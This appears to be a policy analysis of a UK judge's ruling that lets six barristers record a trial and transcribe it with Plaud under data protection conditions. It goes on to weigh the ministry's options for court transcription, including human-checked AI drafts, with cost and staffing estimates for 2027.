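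Rule 6.9 of the Criminal Procedure Rules governs how people ask for permission. In the 2020 version, applicants had to notify the other parties and explain why the court should agree. The judge could then limit where, when and for what purpose they used the device, to protect reporting restrictions and the fairness of the trial. For example, a witness who has yet to give evidence might hear or read what earlier witnesses said and change their account to fit.

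All six barristers in the case applied together. They wanted to stop taking notes by hand so they could concentrate on the evidence, which included many technical exhibits, and still have an accurate record to prepare from. Judge Rimmer accepted that this would probably make them more productive and their arguments about the evidence more accurate. He said the arrangement existed only because the Crown Court lacked "reliable provision of instant daily transcripts to professional court users", which courts in countries such as Australia have. He would welcome the day when accurate automated transcripts are available to all such users.

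#### The conditions

The barristers may use the recordings only for their work on the trial. Each of them gave an assurance that they are registered to handle other people's data and will comply with data protection law and the judge's conditions. Rose reports these main restrictions:

- The device may only record sound and transcribe it internally, without the internet.
- A barrister who wants an outside service may upload the audio to Plaud.ai, with a set level of encryption.
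- The audio must not stay in cloud storage, and the barrister must delete it from Plaud immediately afterwards.
- Nobody may pass the recording to anyone else or make it available for training large language models.
- The barristers must delete their recordings as soon as practicable after the trial.

Plaud sells small recorders and an online transcription service. The judge chose it because it was the only service whose security the court had been able to consider, so the ruling doesn't show that Plaud is safer or more accurate than its rivals. An online service has to hold the audio on its computers while transcribing it, so the ban on cloud storage presumably means nothing may remain there afterwards. The court would find it hard to check that a company had deleted every copy.

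The ban on training is easier to justify than to enforce, because it is very hard to remove what a model has learned from a recording, and a trial may contain details that the law protects for life. It is less clear whether a barrister could ask a language model to summarise the day's evidence if the model is not trained on it. The judge allowed the recordings to be used only for transcription, so the safer reading is that the barrister could not.

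Rose mentions a duty to delete the recordings but doesn't mention one for the text. Barristers normally keep their notes, so some of these transcripts may be kept after the audio is deleted. If an appeal depended on a disputed answer, the lawyers would need the court's official recording to settle it. The deletion rule is reasonable because that recording exists and the private copies mainly add a risk of leaks.

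#### What lawyers want from a transcript

Judge Rimmer's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and he tied it to the circumstances of this application. It concerns six barristers in one technically complicated case, so it is weak evidence of how many lawyers want daily transcripts. But he expects such requests to become more common. If every group of barristers has to apply separately, judges will spend time setting conditions and assessing the security of each product.

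At eScribers' overnight rate, a transcript of a five-hour court day currently costs lawyers £1,132.50 before VAT. Court staff also have two working days to process each order, so an overnight transcript may arrive after the witness has finished giving evidence. The delay is mostly administrative, since software could transcribe the whole day in under a minute.

Lawyers can also tolerate more errors than victims can, because they heard the evidence and can check a passage against the audio before quoting it. A draft as accurate as the Irish ones would be good enough to find what a witness said about an exhibit. Daily drafts for lawyers could therefore be a sensible first use of Justice Transcribe in the Crown Court. If better notes do save time in court, reducing the backlog would also be a reason for the ministry to supply transcripts.

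A service run by HMCTS would have other advantages over private recorders. Everyone would work from the same text, the service would use the courtroom's built-in microphones, and sensitive audio wouldn't be stored on six personal devices. The drafts would need a clear warning that they are unofficial, and HMCTS would have to keep them from witnesses who had not yet given evidence.

A victim could in principle apply under rule 6.9 too, but the ruling helps victims very little. Complainants are often witnesses, many don't attend the rest of the trial, and nobody can apply to record a hearing that has already happened.

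### The deadlines in 2027

Victims gain the right to free transcripts of sentencing remarks in spring 2027, and the ministry's framework agreement with its transcription companies ends that June, so the present companies will probably type the first free transcripts. The June date is consistent with the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* (2026), which reported in April that the current contracts were due for renewal the following year.

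The June date may not be final. A framework agreement sets the terms on which a public body can place contracts, and those contracts can often continue after the framework ends. It is unclear whether the ministry plans to use that option or has begun to look for new suppliers.

The ministry will also find it hard to know how much transcription to buy, because nobody knows how many victims will ask for free transcripts of sentencing remarks. In February it told Parliament that its reforms would bring audio recording to every magistrates' court, which would create a new source of orders. A contract based on past sales could be far too small.

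The ministry has three main choices: renew on the present terms, buy AI drafts checked by a company's staff, or do the work itself. The table shows roughly how many people are involved. It uses the same estimates as before: 5 hours to type an hour of speech, 1.5 to 2.25 hours to correct an AI draft, and 1,600 hours in a working year. The last column is based on suppliers' total sales in 2024 and a price of £150 per hour of speech.

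| | 10,000 sets of sentencing remarks | All court and tribunal transcripts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of speech | 2,500 | 35,000 |
| Full-time staff to type it | 8 | 110 |
| Full-time staff to correct AI drafts | 2 to 4 | 33 to 50 |

These figures leave out redaction, administration and managers.

Renewing the contracts on their present terms is the safest way to get through spring 2027, because the companies already have trained staff and access to the recordings. But the ministry would keep paying prices based on human typing. If the new contracts allowed the companies to draft with speech recognition, they could do less than half the work for the same money. The ministry should at least require them to disclose which transcripts began as machine drafts, since any errors that checkers miss are likely to be plausible ones.

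Buying AI drafts that people have checked would pass on some of the saving. One company earns £30 for each hour of typing. At that rate, correcting an AI draft would cost £45 to £67.50 for each hour of speech, compared with £150 now. The real saving would be smaller, because redaction and administration would take as long as before. Even on these favourable figures, a ten-day trial would cost £2,250 to £3,375 before VAT, which is much less than today but still more than many victims could pay.

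This option also needs better quality control than the present one. A company that earns a fixed price per folio makes more money if its staff check faster, and a hurried check is hard to detect because the text reads well. The ministry could pay a second company to retype a random sample of hearings from the audio and cut the first company's payment if it had missed too many errors. The second company could be one of the five that already cover the Crown Court.

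Bringing transcription in-house would keep the recordings within the ministry and let HMCTS use one system for lawyers' daily drafts, staff searches and official transcripts. But HMCTS would have to recruit and train checkers, take over redaction and certify the transcripts. It would also have to answer complaints about its own work, whereas now it can hold an outside company to a contract.

The ministry could make different choices for different kinds of hearing. Sentencing remarks are the easiest to transcribe, and a handful of checkers could manage 10,000 sets a year. HMCTS could bring those in-house first, leave trials with the companies, and send them any sentencing remarks its own team couldn't keep up with. To be ready by spring, it would have to hire that team over the winter, before the study had published anything. Starting later in 2027 looks more realistic, because HMCTS would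 then know from the first few months of free transcripts how many people request them.
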